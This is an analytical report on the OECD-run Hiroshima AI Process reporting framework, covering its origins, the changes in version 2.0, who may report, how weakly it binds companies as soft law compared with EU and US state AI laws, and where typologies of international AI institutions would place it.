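# The OECD Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework as a soft-law transparency regime

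## What the reporting framework is and how it came about

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire and public register through which companies and other organisations describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it for the G7, the group in which Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate policy with the European Union. The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members, mostly rich market economies, compare policies and agree common standards. Organisations report against a code of conduct with 11 actions, which the G7 agreed in 2023. The OECD opened the first version of the questionnaire in February 2025 and replaced it with version 2.0 on 28 May 2026.

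### From Hiroshima to the first questionnaire

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, and directed their ministers to work out a common approach to generative AI. By late October, Reuters reported, the ministers had an 11-point code for companies ready for approval. In a leaders' statement, the G7 (2023) then welcomed a set of Guiding Principles, which in their final form apply to everyone who builds or uses AI, and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code), which gives developers more detailed guidance. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework that included the Code as an integral part (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 2024).

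The idea of a reporting system was already in the Code. In its preamble, the G7 governments committed to proposing, in consultation with the OECD, "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. They also presented the Code as a stopgap, for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and as a "living document" that they would review.

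Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and made the Code's implementation one of its priorities. Ministers met in Verona and Trento that March and committed to carrying the Hiroshima documents forward in the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually known as the Trento Declaration. In line with that declaration, a G7 working group asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations voluntarily apply the Code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD and the G7 members then spent some months on a draft, with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups.

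In July the OECD (2024) announced a pilot of the draft. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that sell AI compliance and auditing services. Five of the countries were G7 members (Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the others were Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. No organisations took part from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency. The pilot ended on 6 September, but its starting date is less certain. The Italian Presidency gives 9 July, while the joint statement from the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), issued on the same day in October, gives 19 July.

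As a result of the pilot, the OECD was to shorten the draft, build an online form, and compare the draft with existing reporting schemes so that companies would not have to do the same work twice. The G7 also wanted a "brand" to identify participating organisations. This became the HAIP Brand, a public listing of reporting organisations on the OECD's website.

The framework opened on 7 February 2025, to coincide with the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD (2025) asked for the first reports by 15 April and has accepted reports on a rolling basis since.

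### The Code's 11 actions and the seven themes

Each action in the Code consists of a headline sentence and a passage of guidance. The guidance is longest for the first action, on risk, where the G7 lists the dangers developers should test for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harm to health or critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; discrimination and breaches of privacy; disinformation; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity. Other actions are much looser, such as the ninth, on using AI to address the world's great problems.

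The OECD grouped its questions about the 11 actions under seven themes: risk identification and evaluation; risk management and information security; transparency reporting; organisational governance and incident management; content authentication and provenance (ways of showing that an AI system made a picture or text); research and investment; and advancing human and global interests. Beside each theme, the OECD listed the numbers of the related actions. The table below lists the related themes for each action.

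| Action in the Code, in short | Themes of the questionnaire that cover it |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks across the AI lifecycle | Risk identification; risk management; research |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | Risk management; governance |
| 3. Publish what systems can do, where they fail and what uses suit them | Transparency |
| 4. Share information and report incidents to industry, governments, civil society and academia | Risk identification; risk management; transparency; governance |
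| 5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk | Transparency; governance |
| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders | Risk identification; risk management |
| 7. Provide ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks | Content provenance; research |
| 8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks | Research |
| 9. Direct AI towards problems such as climate, health and education | Human and global interests |
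| 10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards | Risk identification; risk management; transparency; governance; content provenance |
| 11. Manage the quality of input data; protect personal data and intellectual property | Risk management; transparency; governance |

The framework covers all 11 actions, but unevenly. Technical standards appear under five themes, while public reporting on what systems can do, which is close to the framework's main purpose, appears under only one. The actions are matched to whole themes rather than individual questions, so a reader who wants to know how a company carries out action 4 has to piece the answer together from four chapters of its report.

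The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, nearly all with a free-text box for the answer. Some were phrased as yes-or-no questions, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" Others were more open, such as "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" The OECD set no page limit and let organisations decide whether to write about one model or the whole company. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports that companies told the OECD they were unsure which it wanted and whether to answer as developers or users of AI. The study also criticises the many questions of the form "does your organization do X", because a company could answer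 them by confirming that it had a policy without describing it.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD revised the questionnaire in early 2026 and tested it with organisations from seven countries. It presented the new version on 28 May at an event beside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. By then, according to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven themes and their action numbers. It has 31 numbered questions, but lettered follow-ups bring the number of answers it calls for to well above 39.

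The biggest change is in how organisations answer. Many questions now begin with a list of boxes to tick, followed by space for free text. For example, on insider threats, a company can tick staff vetting, monitoring for unauthorised access, training and escalation procedures, and then describe its main security measures in its own words. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from November 2026, explains that this format lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how each carries it out. This makes reports easier to compare, but the list also gives organisations the expected answers, unlike a blank text box. Ticking "internal red teaming" (having one's own people attack the system to find its weak points) takes little effort, and most of the information will still have to come from the text that follows.

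Respondents now state their role. Model developers design and train models, application developers build products on top of them, and deployers put the products to use. The OECD had announced that each group could concentrate on the questions most relevant to it, but all three use the same form, with icons showing the roles for which the OECD recommends each question. It recommends 21 of the 31 questions for all three roles and only one, on the sources of training data, for model developers alone. Deployers can skip nine questions and application developers can skip one.

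The change of scope matters more than the icons. The G7 addressed the Code to organisations "developing the most advanced AI systems", but the questionnaire about its application now explicitly includes deployers. Some deployers had already reported under version 1. Bogen and colleagues point out that the Code allows many kinds of bodies to endorse it, including universities and public authorities. Still, a firm that only uses other organisations' models is reporting against a text written mainly for developers.

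Version 1 did not mention AI agents, which can plan, act and use tools with some independence, but they now come up in several places. The main question is whether the organisation develops or deploys such systems. If it does, it ticks the controls it applies: limits on what the agent may do, human approval or interruption, monitoring, and logs of the agent's actions. It can also choose "Not currently implemented". The OECD also asks whether organisations assess the risks of several agents interacting, can stop an agent mid-task or withdraw its permissions, and tell users when a system is acting on their behalf.

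Small firms use the same form as larger ones. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations that lack the staff or knowledge to answer everything, but the OECD instead made the common form easier to fill in. A firm may leave blank the stages of the AI lifecycle it has no part in, and on several security questions it can tick a box to state that its contracts leave the matter to a model or infrastructure provider. It may also give its size, in four bands from fewer than 10 employees to 250 or more, but the questions are the same for all sizes.

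The form mentions systemic risks only in passing. EU law uses the term for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. The phrase "indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks" appears once, in a tick box about what an organisation's public documentation contains. The same box covers capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and the thresholds follow an "or", so a company that has published nothing on thresholds can still tick it honestly. Question 1A is more demanding. The OECD asks for a free-text answer on how the organisation defines the point at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" if left unmitigated. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. The OECD does not set its own threshold in either place.

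The OECD left some edits out of its announced list of key updates. Version 2.0 replaces two questions on the UN Sustainable Development Goals with a general one on societal or public benefit. The OECD also now asks about data quality, fairness and "differential outcomes across user groups" instead of harmful bias. Two additions come from commitments that AI companies made in New Delhi in February 2026, one on testing models in under-represented languages and the other on publishing statistics about how people use AI.

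The OECD also wants companies to be able to reuse work they have done for regulators. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French research centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions touch on matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those show strong or partial alignment. The aligned questions make up a little under half of the questionnaire, so a company that already complies with EU law can reuse some of its work but still has much to write.

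### Who runs and backs the framework

The OECD's secretariat, its permanent staff, maintains the questionnaire, receives and publishes the reports, and writes analyses of them. The G7, whose presidency changes every year, sets the political direction. Japan started the process in 2023, Italy commissioned the reporting framework in 2024, Canada held the presidency when the first reports appeared in 2025, and France hosted the launch of version 2.0.

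Japan has also gathered support outside the G7. In May 2024 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary association of governments that support what its members call the spirit of the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. A Partners Community for companies, international organisations and others followed in February 2025. By October of that year, the Friends Group had 57 countries and one region and the Partners Community had 26 organisations, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The most recent figures are 66 countries and regions and 38 organisations, from the action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026)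 adopted in Tokyo on 16 March.

Most of the activities in the plan are workshops, seminars and the sharing of material on websites, and members take them on voluntarily. The partners that lead them include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the United Nations Development Programme and a preparatory school in South Korea. Several of these companies also report under the framework they are promoting. However, Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework's design had filed a report by the time of their study.

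### Which countries qualify

Under the OECD's published rules, a reporting organisation must be based in a jurisdiction that belongs to the OECD, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, or has adhered to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. The Global Partnership is an intergovernmental initiative that has combined with the OECD's own AI work. The Recommendation is the 2019 standard that contains the OECD AI Principles, and countries outside the OECD can also adhere to it. A government's membership of the Friends Group does not entitle organisations in its country to report.

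In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries that did not clearly meet any of these conditions: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus belong to the European Union, which has itself adhered to the Recommendation, but it is unclear whether that makes organisations based there eligible. The other ten fall short because eligibility depends on a tie to the OECD or one of its instruments, and joining the Friends Group only expresses political support.

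This has some logic, because the G7 wrote the Code to build on the OECD AI Principles, and a government that adheres to the Recommendation has accepted those principles. But one odd result is that Thailand's foreign ministry is helping to lead the Friends Group's 2026 workshops on the OECD principles and the reporting framework, although Thai companies were on the January list of those that could not report. Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to organisations from every Friends Group country. When the OECD announced version 2.0 four months later, it stressed wider participation by small firms and deployers but announced no change to the list of eligible jurisdictions.

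The rules do not name China, but the same three conditions imply that organisations based there cannot take part. China is not a member of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, and it has not adhered to the Recommendation. The register therefore leaves out developers based in one of the leading AI countries. It is unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Japan could take part, because the OECD's published conditions refer to where the reporting organisation "is based" and contain nothing about ownership.

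### One report from start to finish

A hypothetical software company in Osaka with 40 employees, which builds a booking agent on another firm's language model and sells it to hotels, would qualify because Japan belongs to the OECD. On the online form, it would tick "application developer" and could choose to give its size. It would probably need more than one session to finish, and the form would let it save its work and come back later.

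Such a company can fill in much of the form quickly. It ticks the cybersecurity measures it takes itself, notes those its model supplier handles under contract, and ticks the controls it has built in for agents. The free-text questions take longer. The company has to explain, for example, who decides that a new version is ready for release, on what evidence, and with which safeguards in place. The OECD requires an answer to every question, but "not applicable" is often enough. In the first round, TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, gave that reply to several sections, saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

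The company then attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and submits them. The secretariat checks that the company is eligible, the form is complete and the links work, but does not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full. If the company has also committed to the Code, its name and logo go into the listing.

The company's next report is due within 12 months, and the OECD may ask for additional information in the meantime. The OECD's rules for participants require this annual update, and an organisation that misses it can lose its place in the listing, but in its press release on version 2.0 the OECD only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. Organisations can submit reports at any time of year, but only those submitted by the cut-off count towards the OECD's next comparative analysis. The OECD has moved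 that cut-off from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

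## Soft law: what binds a company that reports

No law obliges the company in Osaka to fill in the OECD's form. Once it has filed a report and joined the listing, though, it has to follow the OECD's rules, several of which contain the word "must". Scholars of international relations call such arrangements soft law. The standard definition comes from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who in 2000 proposed describing international rules along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how exactly it states what they have to do. Delegation is how much authority a third party has to interpret and apply it.

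Shaffer and Pollack (2010) use the same scheme in *Hard vs. Soft Law*. They call an arrangement hard if it is strong on all three dimensions, as international trade law nearly is, and soft if it is weak on any of them. A formally binding treaty can therefore be soft if it is so vague that the parties may do almost as they like.

### Whether law can be soft at all

Some lawyers think the term "soft law" is confused. Jan Klabbers argued in 1996 that soft law is a logical mistake because law cannot be "more or less binding". Klabbers later added that officials can use soft law to hide their exercise of power at citizens' expense. Prosper Weil had warned in 1983 that rules of varying strength might destabilise the whole system of international norms.

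Shaffer and Pollack reply that the answer depends on when one asks. A judge settling a dispute has to know whether a text binds, and for that purpose Klabbers is right. But negotiators can loosen a formally binding commitment by adding exceptions, using wording that only encourages, or leaving out any supervisor. A non-binding text can also influence how a judge reads a binding one.

This reply works better for states than for companies, partly because international enforcement is weak. A binding treaty may have no court to enforce it, so the gap between binding and non-binding can be small in practice. A company faces domestic courts and regulators that can fine it, so its lawyers will first want to know whether the reporting framework is legally binding, and it is not. The three dimensions still help identify what constrains the company apart from legal duty.

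### Grading the Code and the reporting procedure

The Code is about as weakly binding as a written norm can be. The G7 governments agreed on it and addressed it to companies, which become committed only by declaring that they are. When the reporting framework launched in 2025, Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, noted that neither the framework nor the Code rests on binding law.

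The reporting procedure is slightly stronger because the OECD attaches conditions to taking part, such as the annual update and the attestation. These resemble the rules of a club, and a company can leave by not filing again.

The attestation comes closest to a legal promise, but it is narrow. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a frequently asked questions (FAQ) page online in June 2026, requires the information to be "accurate and true to the best of their knowledge at the time of submission". A company keeps this promise even if it is honestly mistaken or drops a safeguard the following week. The OECD does not say in the FAQ that a named executive must sign. The offline copy of the version 2.0 questionnaire has no attestation clause, so companies presumably attest in the online form.

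The Code gives detailed guidance on risk, but its action on the world's great problems is much less precise. The reporting procedure is exact about form and timing but much less so about how good or how detailed an answer has to be. On the security of testing, for instance, the OECD lets respondents fill in the checklist "at the level of detail they consider appropriate".

The Code and the procedure differ most in delegation. The G7 gave nobody the authority to decide what the Code means or whether a company has followed it. The procedure involves a low level of delegation. The OECD secretariat can, for example, ask for more information and remove a company from the listing, but it has no authority to rule that a company has broken the Code. The OECD states on the register that the listing does not certify compliance.

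### Which rules on checking now apply

Two of the OECD's statements about checking submissions seem to conflict. In its FAQ, the OECD promises that the secretariat will check eligibility, completeness and links, but will not assess substance. In a disclaimer still on the register on 30 November 2026, it states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions prior to publication".

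The disclaimer and the FAQ were both online on 18 June 2026, three weeks after the launch of version 2.0, so the disclaimer does not appear to have replaced the FAQ. The two are compatible, since the FAQ checks concern who is reporting and whether the form is complete, while the disclaimer concerns what the answers contain. Both probably apply, which would mean that the secretariat makes three formal checks without reviewing the content. The link check is the one awkward point, because opening a link to see that it works is arguably a very small review of content.

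The sentence about not reviewing content is new to the disclaimer. It was not in the version 1 disclaimer that the OECD displayed in March 2026, although the OECD had already ruled out assessing substance in its FAQ at the time. The new disclaimer also makes organisations responsible for anything they disclose "intentionally or inadvertently", and by submitting they confirm that they have the necessary internal approvals. The disclaimer is probably meant mainly to protect the OECD if a company publishes a trade secret by accident or makes a false claim.

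It is less clear whether the secretariat completes its formal checks before publication. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the register lists 2 October as the publication date for all of them. The secretariat had time to check them before then, but the shared date may only mean that it uploaded them in one batch.

### How a company can lose its place in the listing

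The only sanction in the OECD's published rules is removal from the listing. The OECD gives four grounds for removal and uses "may" for all of them, so removal is never automatic. The rules refer only to the listing page, so a removed company's reports might stay in the register.

One ground is that the organisation was not based in an eligible jurisdiction. The secretariat can establish this from company records, and it already checked the organisation's location when the report came in.

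Another is that the organisation has not reported for over a year. This is easy to check, and the register suggests that the OECD has been lenient. Every organisation that filed in the first half of 2025 and has filed again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, took more than 12 months to do so. The change of questionnaire in May 2026 may explain the delay. As of 30 November, the latest reports from nine other organisations were more than a year old: ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. According to the OECD (2026), five of them (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) had pledged to report under version 2.0. Old reports stay in the register as a record, so their presence there does not show that these nine are still in the listing. If they are, the OECD is not applying its own deadline.

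A company can also lose its place by failing to answer a request for a "complementary submission" in time. The OECD would know whether a company had answered, but it has not published how long companies have to respond. It may separately ask for supporting information that it will not publish, but refusing to provide this information is not a listed ground for removal. This is unfortunate because the secretariat would need confidential evidence if it ever wanted to test a claim.

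The remaining ground is the only one that concerns substance. The OECD may remove an organisation if "it is found" that it acted out of line with its submission or knowingly gave inaccurate information. The OECD does not say who makes that finding. Its published rules contain no complaints procedure, standard of proof or right of reply. Because the secretariat does not check substance, the evidence would have to come from outside, such as from a whistleblower, journalist, court or regulator.

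Recent events show how hard this would be to apply. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed reports under version 2.0, and both have since had to answer questions from the European Commission about safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. An incident alone would not make a company's conduct inconsistent with its report, since good safeguards sometimes fail. Someone would have to show that a safeguard the company had described was missing or switched off. The Commission's questions might produce such evidence, but the OECD's published rules do not provide for the secretariat to receive it.

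This ground for removal also has the perverse effect of making a modest or vague report the safest, because it measures conduct against the company's own report rather than the Code. A company that describes ambitious controls on its AI agents and then falls short risks removal, while one that truthfully reports having no controls does not. A company must commit to the Code to be listed, but breaking the Code is not itself a ground for removal.

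There appears to be no public record of the OECD removing an organisation. This is weak evidence that none has been removed, because the OECD's published rules do not require it to announce removals. Removal would be a small penalty for most companies, which would lose a logo on a web page and any goodwill it brought. *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, a page on the European Commission's Futurium platform, describes the framework's tone as "deliberately non-punitive", with no ranking or scoring of organisations.

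### Binding duties on the same companies

Some of the companies in the register also have to disclose information by law. The table compares the framework with the EU's AI Act and two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. For the state laws, it uses the terms settled in 2025.

| Regime | Who must disclose | What, and to whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting framework | Nobody; eligible organisations may | Answers to the questionnaire, to the public | Removal from the listing |
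| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Technical documentation, to the EU AI Office on request and to firms building on the model; a summary of training content, to the public; serious incidents with the most capable models, to the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework and a report on each new model, to the public; critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use, to the state's emergency services office | $1 million per violation |
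| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models | A safety framework, to the public; safety incidents, to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose the fines in the table, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later, on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).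 For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The EU also has a code of practice for these models, which is voluntary in a different sense from the G7's Code. A provider can decline to sign, as Meta did according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, but the Act still binds it and it must show compliance another way. Signatories keep standardised documentation on each model for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must give information to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* notes that the drafters only encouraged them to consider what they could make public. The main exception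 is the public summary of training content, which the Hellenic Copyright Organization lists among the duties of every provider.

EU regulators can therefore learn much more than the OECD can, but the public may learn less from a company's EU paperwork than from a good voluntary report. The AI Office, unlike the OECD, has the power to check what companies tell it, but legal power alone does not ensure that checks happen. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and two other organisations argue that the most demanding EU duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to build the capacity to verify them.

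SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a closer comparison because it also relies on companies publicly describing their own practices. California's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer does not follow its own published framework. The OECD can remove a company on much the same ground, if it acts out of line with its report, but California has an official to bring the case and a court to decide it. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The wording of that ban would seem to cover statements in a report to the OECD. If so, a large developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a false answer that the secretariat would never check.

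New York's version is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee it. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The duties these laws place on model developers would not apply to the Osaka company, because it uses someone else's model. It might have to tell European hotel guests that they are talking to an AI system. But for many small firms in the register, the OECD's questionnaire probably covers more of their risk management than any AI law does.

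### Does soft law lead to binding law or keep it away?

Shaffer and Pollack describe two ways soft and hard law can support each other. Governments may begin with a non-binding text and later turn it into law, or pass a law and fill in the details with non-binding guidance. But they add that states or companies may also promote soft law to undermine hard law they dislike.

The order of events fits the idea of soft law as a first step. The G7 presented the Code as a stopgap in 2023. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, California and New York followed in 2025, and European enforcement began in 2026. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (interface, 2025) places the Hiroshima principles and companies' voluntary Seoul commitments in the same series of initiatives as the EU's rules.

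But the order of events does not show that the Code caused any of this. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Hiroshima summit. A better explanation for the resemblance, from Inside Global Tech, is that the 2019 OECD AI Principles informed both the Code and the AI Act. That supports the idea that soft law can prepare the way for binding law, but the example is the Principles rather than the Code. The reporting framework opened only in February 2025, after the AI Act had become law. It could have influenced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the safety frameworks that several companies published after the Seoul commitments are a more obvious model for a duty to publish one.

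Hard law has also influenced soft law. The EU's code of practice is soft law that fills in the details of a binding act, and in version 2.0 the OECD names it as one of the frameworks an organisation might follow when it classifies risks. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) had urged the AI Office to share with the OECD what it learned from writing the code.

Soft law does not seem to have displaced binding law in Europe, where companies now face more legal duties than when the G7 agreed the Code. The EU has retreated once, postponing its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Those rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models, and there is no sign that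 the reporting framework contributed to the delay.

The case is harder to judge in countries without such a law, because nobody can observe what their governments would have done without the Code. A government could point to voluntary reports as a reason not to legislate, and companies have an obvious interest in encouraging this. A government accepting a report to the OECD in place of a legal filing would be clearer evidence of displacement. The OECD gives governments little basis for doing so, since it states on the register that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. Ségerie and Salter of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, writing on the OECD's website in September 2026, also present the framework as a complement to EU regulation rather than a replacement.

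## Norm-setting and monitoring: where typologies of AI institutions would place the framework

The term "soft law" describes how weakly the framework binds companies, not what the OECD does by running it. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have sorted existing and proposed AI institutions by function, such as building scientific agreement, writing rules or checking compliance. The two functions that matter most here are norm-setting and monitoring. Norm-setting means stating how actors ought to behave, whether or not anyone checks. Monitoring means collecting information about conduct and comparing it with a norm, though researchers disagree about whether it must include an outside check.

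The G7 regarded the framework as monitoring, the word it used in both the Code and its request to the OECD. The best-known typologies predate the first questionnaire and so do not cover the framework, but most of their definitions are clear enough to apply to it.

### Eight functions and four model institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the most explicit list of functions for such institutions. Its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and included Duncan Snidal, who had helped write the standard definition of soft law. Four of the eight functions concern science and access: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems), and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards,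 supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power and data. The paper then outlines four institutions that could perform these functions.

| Model institution | Main work | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Expert consensus on opportunities and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Norms and standards, help with implementation, possibly monitoring | The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
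| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing advanced AI and widening access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Joint research on safety | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |

The Governance Organization is the closest match for what the G7 and the OECD do together. Ho and colleagues define norm-setting as establishing "guidelines and standards around how AI can be developed, deployed and regulated", which the G7 did when it agreed the Code. They define monitoring compliance as conducting audits or evaluations and issuing certificates or licences "to ensure adherence to international standards and agreements".

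The paper also has a table of the bodies already doing each kind of work. It lists the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, under consensus-building, and two international standards bodies under norm-setting. The cells for implementation support and monitoring are empty. The paper appeared in July 2023, about three months before the G7 agreed the Code, so an updated table would need to add the G7 under norm-setting. Whether the OECD could now go under monitoring depends on what counts as monitoring, and the paper is inconsistent about that.

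### Does self-reporting count as monitoring?

The framework is not monitoring by the definition in the list. The OECD does not audit companies, evaluate their models or issue licences. It expressly denies that it certifies compliance, although the listing looks a little like a certificate.

Later in the paper, though, Ho and colleagues describe monitoring as a range. The least intrusive form is "self-reporting of compliance with international standards", and their example is the Paris Agreement on climate change. Bodies such as the FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) go somewhat further by checking whether jurisdictions have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Inspections of large data centres, like the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites, would be more intrusive still. Ho and colleagues add that states may be harder to persuade to accept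 more intrusive monitoring.

These two accounts conflict. A state that only files its own report has not been audited or certified, so the definition in the list excludes the paper's own example. The wider account is probably closer to what the authors meant, since it is more detailed and they also note in a footnote that monitoring varies greatly in intrusiveness. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos read the paper the same way. Their literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, *International AI Institutions* (2023), published two months later, lists self-reporting first among the ways the proposed organisation could monitor compliance.

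Even on the wider account, the framework only partly qualifies, because Ho and colleagues write of self-reporting *of compliance*, while the OECD asks mainly about practices. A completed report is therefore not a statement that the company has carried out action 1 or action 4. *Unmitigated* (2026), an analysis of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, notes that version 2.0 also does not ask which AI risks an organisation is exposed to, or which safeguard addresses which risk. The first action in the Code is to identify and reduce risks, yet a company could describe its whole risk management process without naming any.

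The Paris Agreement also demands more than the framework does. Article 13 obliges states to report, and technical experts review their reports, whereas reporting to the OECD is optional and nobody there reviews the content. If the Paris Agreement marks the least intrusive end of monitoring, the framework falls just outside that range because it is slightly less intrusive.

How much the missing check matters depends on what the framework is for. Ho and colleagues, who also match their functions to goals, mark norm-setting and implementation support as useful for harmonising regulation between countries, and monitoring as unnecessary. They mark monitoring "maybe" for ensuring safe development and use, and "yes" only for managing geopolitical risks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes interoperability between countries' governance frameworks as a key objective of the Hiroshima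 process. If that were the only objective, Ho and colleagues would see no need for the OECD to monitor anyone. But the G7 also wrote the Code to make advanced AI safer, and the missing check is a more serious weakness for that purpose.

### Seven models, with the OECD already in one of them

Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and setting norms, coordinating policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, running joint research, and spreading access to AI and its benefits. Researchers still use both this scheme and the four-model scheme from Ho and colleagues. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses both to describe the field, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relies on the seven models, and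 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relies on the four.

Maas and Villalobos name the OECD and the G7 as examples of political consensus-building and norm-setting institutions. Such institutions help states agree on how to respond to a problem. They can also set norms by "establishing, as soft law, informal standards for behavior", for example when talks on a stricter regime have stalled. The Code, as a stopgap, fits this description well. The OECD and the G7 are also clubs whose members already agree on a good deal, and Maas and Villalobos think this lets such groups move faster.

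The Code tells companies what to do, and the model already includes this kind of norm-setting, although Maas and Villalobos define the model by what it does for states. Their examples of soft law include an environmental management standard, forestry certification schemes and the chemical company BASF's code of conduct, all of which apply to businesses.

The reporting procedure is harder to place, because Maas and Villalobos do not define monitoring separately. They list it as one possible task of coordinating bodies such as the World Trade Organization, ICAO, the IMO and the FATF. Such bodies may regulate a technology in detail, help states carry out agreed policies, harmonise those policies, certify "industries or jurisdictions", or monitor and enforce norms. Of these tasks, harmonisation best fits the framework. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also emphasises harmonisation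 in the Hiroshima process, describing public reporting as a way of making regulation interoperable. The OECD has done practical work of this kind by comparing its questionnaire with EU rules. It has ruled out certifying industries, which would put companies directly under an international body.

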